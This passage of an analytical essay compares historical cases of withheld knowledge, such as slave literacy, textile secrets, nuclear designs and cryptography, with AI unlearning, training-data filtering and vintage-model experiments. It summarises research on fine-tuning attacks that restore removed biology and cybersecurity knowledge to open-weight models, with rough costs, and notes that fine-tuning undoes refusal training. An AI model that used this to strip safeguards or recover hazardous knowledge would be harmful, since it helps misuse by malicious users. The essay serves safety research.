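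Recent reporting on AI in physics makes the same distinction. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Chang, 2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article, contrasts physics with mathematics, parts of which AI has already transformed. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) reports that AI now solves difficult physics problems but that experiments must still confirm the theories.

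Having the data may not be enough either. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but instead of Newton's law it came up with a different, incorrect law for each system. This was a specialised model, so the result is weak evidence about the general-purpose systems that now prove theorems.

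Some withheld knowledge should therefore be harder than the rest for a model to recover by reasoning. A weakness in a cipher is mathematical, and a model can often test an attack on the cipher itself. A recipe for growing a virus depends on how cells behave, so a model that proposes ten plausible recipes still needs a laboratory to find out which ones work. Some research groups are already building systems in which an AI plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI revises its ideas. A model with access to such a system could measure some of what its developer left out.

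## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the five historical cases with the four kinds of AI experiment.

| Case | Knowledge withheld | From whom | Main route of return | Share reached | Cost of first recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literacy in the American South | Writing, later reading too | Enslaved people | Supply from outside | About 5–10% could read | Eight months with a teacher, years without a regular one |
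| Schooling in Ireland and Afghanistan | Catholic teaching; girls' secondary education | Irish Catholics; Afghan girls | Supply from outside | Unknown in Ireland, a tiny fraction in Afghanistan | Very little, because teachers were already there |
| British machinery | Designs and trade skills | Foreign manufacturers | Supply from outside | 15 American spinning mills by 1808 | Two months to a year after Slater reached Rhode Island |
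| Nuclear secrecy | Bomb designs | Other governments | Re-derivation, with some help from spies and veterans | About nine countries by the mid-1990s | Three person-years for a design on paper |
| Secret cryptography | New methods | Everyone outside a few organisations | Re-derivation | Everyone, after publication | Three months to at least 16 years |
| Unlearning | Biology, cybersecurity | Users of the model | Recovery from traces | Not measured | Ten unrelated training examples |
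| Filtering | Biology, medicine, viral proteins | Users of the model | Supply from outside | Not measured | 0.1 million to 305 million tokens, for under $100 |
| Single missing facts | A city's name, a family relationship | Users of the model | Re-derivation, or supply in the prompt | Not measured | One prompt, if the user has the fact |
| Vintage models | Everything after a cutoff date | The model | Accidental leaks of later text | Not measured | No major discovery recovered so far |

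The historical cases suggest five patterns. The AI results partly support two and count against one, and nobody has properly tested the other two.

1. Withheld knowledge usually returns through supply from outside. *Partly confirmed.*
2. Never teaching something works for longer than hiding what a learner already knows. *Partly confirmed.*
3. Learners find something faster once they know it is possible. *Untested.*
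4. Tacit skill spreads more slowly than statements. *Untested.*
5. A ban can hold back most learners even when a few get through. *Failed for open-weight models.*

### Where the knowledge came from

In three of the five historical cases, learners got the withheld knowledge mainly from outside sources. In the other two, trained scientists could work out much of it by reasoning and calculation, whereas nobody can work out the alphabet that way.

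Filtered models fit the more common pattern. Attackers restored the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the subject, and pasting an abstract into the prompt was enough for simple questions. Vintage models also fit, since the little they know about later events seems to come mostly from misdated documents.

Unlearned models regained knowledge mainly from traces left in their weights. Leftover traces were not the main route to the withheld knowledge in any of the historical cases. The nearest parallel is the DES cipher, whose published design contained traces of IBM's secret technique. Someone who knew only the history would probably have missed the main way unlearning fails.

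### Never taught or only hidden

Most Black Southerners who did not learn to read as children never caught up, even after emancipation. The Taliban, by contrast, cannot take back what older girls learned before 2021.

The AI results are consistent with this when an attacker has no text on the missing subject. Training on unrelated text restores the missing knowledge in an unlearned model, but not in a model whose training data was filtered. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

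The advantage of filtering is less certain when the attacker has the text. In Rathi and Radford's test, document filtering was barely harder to undo than RMU, although filtering out single tokens was much harder to undo.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on biology questions for 293 steps, repeating every run three times. Afterward, the unfiltered model answered 68.9 percent of the training questions correctly, and the filtered one 58.5 percent. The researchers then rewrote the filtered model's weights in a way that left all its answers the same but changed how it responded to training. (Different weights can produce identical outputs, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12.) After fine-tuning,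 the rewritten model reached 69.3 percent, eliminating the gap.

The same trick worked in reverse. The unfiltered model originally reached 60 percent in 125 steps, and the filtered one in 150. After a rewrite meant to slow it down, the unfiltered model took 225 steps, although it had lost no knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once one allows for this effect. That seems too strong. A model can memorise its training questions, so its score on other questions is better evidence. On those, the rewritten filtered model got 54.0 percent, against 60.0 percent for the original unfiltered model, though the gap is uncertain with only three runs each. The experiment also compared filtering against no protection, not against unlearning. But it shows that the number of steps an attack takes is a poor measure of what a model has lost, because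 a change to the weights that takes little compute can raise or lower that number.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that even complete removal, which Deeb and Roger had defined as leaving no statistical trace of a fact in the weights, would not guarantee slow recovery. Their example is a model that gives the same output to every question, and so reveals nothing, but can learn the right answers in a single training step. How quickly a model learns the answers depends on how well the rest of its weights have prepared it to learn them. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were in a similar position, because they knew no secrets but had excellent training.

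The timing of both teaching and suppression also matters. When Rosati and colleagues moved a fixed amount of target text to different points in a small model's training, the model tended to relearn it faster if the text had come later. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression also had more effect when it came late. In their 521-million-parameter model, suppressing medical knowledge from the beginning gave about 85 percent as much resistance as starting late, with less harm to other abilities.

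### Knowing that something is possible

Historical evidence from two cases suggests that knowing a solution exists helps people find it. General Groves thought the great secret of the bomb was that it worked, and outsiders quickly found RSA once Diffie and Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman themselves are a counterexample, since they had no proof that a solution existed.

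No AI experiment has isolated the effect of knowing that a solution exists. Hla's model of pre-1900 physics received Einstein's thought experiment, which is a much bigger hint. Multiple-choice tests reveal even more, because they include the right answer among the options. A proper test would give the same unsolved problem to two copies of a vintage model and tell only one of them that somebody had solved it. The models would have to be able to solve it sometimes, and today's vintage models are too weak for that.

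The effect may matter less for attackers, because someone who wants to restore a filtered model already knows that other models have the missing knowledge and that fine-tuning can supply it.

### Skills and statements

Textile mechanics and weapons designers took years to pass on their skill, while a drawing or a formula could travel in a letter.

The AI tests mostly measure what a model can state. The closest to a test of skill is talkie's attempt at programming, and its poor results are weak evidence because talkie is a weak model.

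The need for practical skill could also slow an attack by limiting who can carry it out. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest attack on *Deep Ignorance* costs $50, but they point out that this assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They also note that some people may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

This regularity may not hold for AI. A mechanic or weapons designer has to train each successor, but copying a model's file copies the abilities stored in its weights, just as it copies facts. The copy would still not supply the manual work done in a laboratory.

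### A few who get through

Under slavery and under the Taliban, the best-placed learners needed little more than a teacher, but most of the excluded people remained untaught, partly because each had to learn separately.

Users can copy a restored model without limit, so one team's work can serve everyone. If a thousand users split the highest estimate for the largest protein model, $79, each would pay about eight cents. For open-weight models, the cost of the first recovery therefore matters far more than the share of people reached.

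The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but is concerned about highly motivated users. This resembles the historical pattern, but it would last only until one of those motivated users shared the modified model. The verdict of failure rests on this argument because none of the experiments measured what share of an open model's users end up with a restored copy. The report adds that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

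Hatz cites research on controlling AI chips that makes a similar point: publishing a model's weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Each new nuclear programme has to obtain its own fissile material, whereas someone with a restored model needs only a computer that can run it. Cryptography is the closest historical match, because a single publication made RSA available to everyone.

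The old pattern could still hold for models that companies keep on their own servers. A user who gets around the safeguards obtains some answers but not the model, and the company can close the account. However, a prompt that works can spread quickly to other users.

### Who wants the knowledge, and what deters them

Douglass wanted to read for his own sake and worked at it for years. With a language model, the person who wants the missing knowledge is usually an outside user, so recovering it depends on that user's skill, money and patience.

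The British bans are the closest parallel, because foreign manufacturers wanted what an artisan carried in his head. Parliament could threaten Slater with penalties and forbid him to take drawings, but it could not make him forget how Arkwright's machines worked. Unlearning tries to make a model forget what it has learned, which is one reason history offers so little evidence about it.

Fear also kept many people from learning. Lucindy Jurdon remembered slave owners who cut off the fingers of people who tried to learn, and Afghan teachers risk prison. Nothing comparable applies to a model. A little fine-tuning undoes most of the effect of refusal training, at no risk to the attacker, though the training may look like intimidation because the model keeps the knowledge and refuses to share it. Laws can deter users, but a company that has released a model's weights cannot see what users do with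 them.

The historical figures for the share of people the knowledge reached therefore probably make withholding look more effective than it would be without threats. However, a developer who trains a model from scratch can choose all of its training text. Slaveholders and the Taliban did not have that much control over what people heard and read, and no other government has had it either.

### Years and tokens

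The length of a delay in human learning cannot be converted into an amount of AI training. The longest attack on *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, which would take a person about five years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the same attack takes nearly ten hours on one H200, a powerful AI chip. The two times are not sensible equivalents, because a model needs far more text than a person does to learn a subject, and an attacker can shorten the run by using more chips.

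Historical delays also include long periods when hardly anyone was trying to acquire the knowledge, as with Arkwright's water frame in America. In an AI experiment, the attack begins immediately and continues until the researchers stop it. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the same kind of barrier lasted longer in both records, but not to convert years of delay into tokens.

### The secrets nobody knows about

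Secrets usually become famous by getting out, so the famous cases could greatly understate how long secrets last. Suppose that secret agencies and their partners discovered twenty cryptographic methods in the 1970s and that outsiders have found only the four whose delays are known. Those four delays would run from a few months to 16 years or more, but the median for all twenty would be over 45 years, because outsiders still haven't found the other sixteen.

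*Thinking through Historical Cases*, an essay on using history as evidence, warns that it is easy to choose cases that support one's view and ignore the others. It also discusses the less obvious problem that historians can construct the same case in different ways. For example, one might blame the illiteracy of enslaved people on the laws against teaching them, and another on slavery itself. The essay considers a proposal to favour the explanation that is more plausible given everything else historians know, but adds that this could be hard to apply. In the literacy case, the comparison of generations gives some reason to favour the second explanation.

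The census and UNESCO figures are less biased than the stories of how people first recovered withheld knowledge. The 1870 census counted both people who could write and people who could not, and UNESCO counts girls who are out of school. The stories feature Douglass and Slater and leave out nearly everyone who tried and failed.

The AI record has biases too. An attack that breaks a safeguard makes a better paper than one that fails, which may make safeguards look weaker than they are. But researchers who propose a defence often run the attacks on it themselves, and they may stop before they find one that works.

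### Mansfield's surveys of industry

A better method is to start with organisations that have secrets and measure how quickly those secrets leak. The economist Edwin Mansfield did this in 1985 with data from 100 American firms. He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year.

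His results are much less prone to selection bias because he did not start from famous leaks. But an average can hide a few secrets that firms kept for decades, and a firm may not know what its rivals have found out.

These leaks were faster than most of the rediscoveries in cryptography, as one would expect if getting knowledge from outside is usually quicker than re-deriving it. Some of the knowledge was even given voluntarily. *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a study based on interviews with managers at 11 American steel minimill firms, found that ten of the firms traded know-how about their production processes.

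After getting the information, a firm still had to spend time and money to imitate the product. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legally imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing the original and took about 70 percent as long. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so the figures for those 14 are the innovating firms' estimates.

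Most of the imitators could see that the product existed and worked, yet on average imitation took more than two-thirds as long as the original development. This suggests that knowing something is possible is of limited help. But the times run from the first research to the first sale, so they include building factories, which that knowledge does little to speed up. The results also varied widely, and for about half the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the original time or longer than the original.

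About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that its patents did not reveal. This fits the evidence that tacit skill spreads slowly.

Mansfield's work also shows that knowledge can spread slowly even when nobody is withholding it. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, an important technique generally took more than ten years from its first commercial use to reach all the major firms. So a ban is not necessarily the reason when only a small share of a group takes up a skill. The slow growth of American spinning mills after Slater also suggests this.

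Expressing recovery or imitation as a share of the original effort avoids converting years into tokens. For the largest protein model, the broadest filter removed 4.8 percent of the training sequences, and restoring the ability took 0.25 to 0.4 percent of the original training compute. If each sequence took about the same amount of compute, recovery used roughly 5 to 8 percent of the compute that training on the removed sequences would have required. That is far below the 65 percent for imitating firms in Mansfield's study. The comparison is rough, because an imitating firm had to develop, make and market a product, while the attacker started with a nearly complete model, which is what an open-weight release provides.

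### Reasoning from historical cases

Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy includes some warnings about reasoning from history. Toby Ord, one of the researchers it covers, notes that history has no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without Soviet spies. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that a single case is a very small sample and that the surviving records may be biased. Ord still argues from the Manhattan Project that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. He could well be right, but one project is weak evidence for a leak rate.

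Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who studied how American officials misused historical comparisons, recommended listing similarities and differences before drawing a lesson. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives an example from 2009, when such a list might have shown why tactics that had worked against insurgents in Iraq might do less well in Afghanistan. The table below lists the similarities and differences between the historical cases and an open-weight model.

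| Case | Could one success quickly serve everyone? | Did an outsider want the learner's knowledge? | Did punishment hold people back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literacy in the American South | No | No | Yes |
| Schooling in Ireland and Afghanistan | No | No | Little in Ireland, a lot in Afghanistan |
| British machinery | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Nuclear secrecy | No | No | Somewhat |
| Secret cryptography | Yes | No | Very little |
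| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Very little |

None of the historical cases matches AI unlearning on all three points. Cryptography matches on two, but people re-derived its secrets, which is not how attackers have restored knowledge to unlearned or filtered models.

Relying on a single analogy is risky. Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) describes how American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after considering only Milford Haven in Wales, which they thought was the most comparable site. Critics objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

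Green and Armstrong tested a more careful procedure. An administrator describes the situation and recruits experts, who list as many analogies as they can and rate how similar each one is. The administrator then makes the forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as choosing the outcome of the most similar case. They tried this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

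Forecasts made this way were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who used their judgement alone, and guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time.

The improvement is modest, since more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They counted experts who could think of no analogy as unaided, which might have made the structured group look better. But those experts did slightly better than the other unaided experts, so this probably does not explain the improvement. The experts were also forecasting what people in conflicts would decide, which is a different kind of question from how fast a network relearns.

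Analogies can be most useful when they replace optimism with a record of what usually happens. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum. His colleagues expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. One of them, asked to recall similar projects, said about 40 percent of the teams had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

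That worked because the colleague could recall many projects of the same kind, including the failures. AI unlearning has only a handful of historical cases to compare it with, and the choice among them largely determines the forecast. Someone who took literacy under slavery as the closest match would expect nine in ten users never to get the withheld knowledge, while someone who chose cryptography would expect everyone to have it soon after the first user did.
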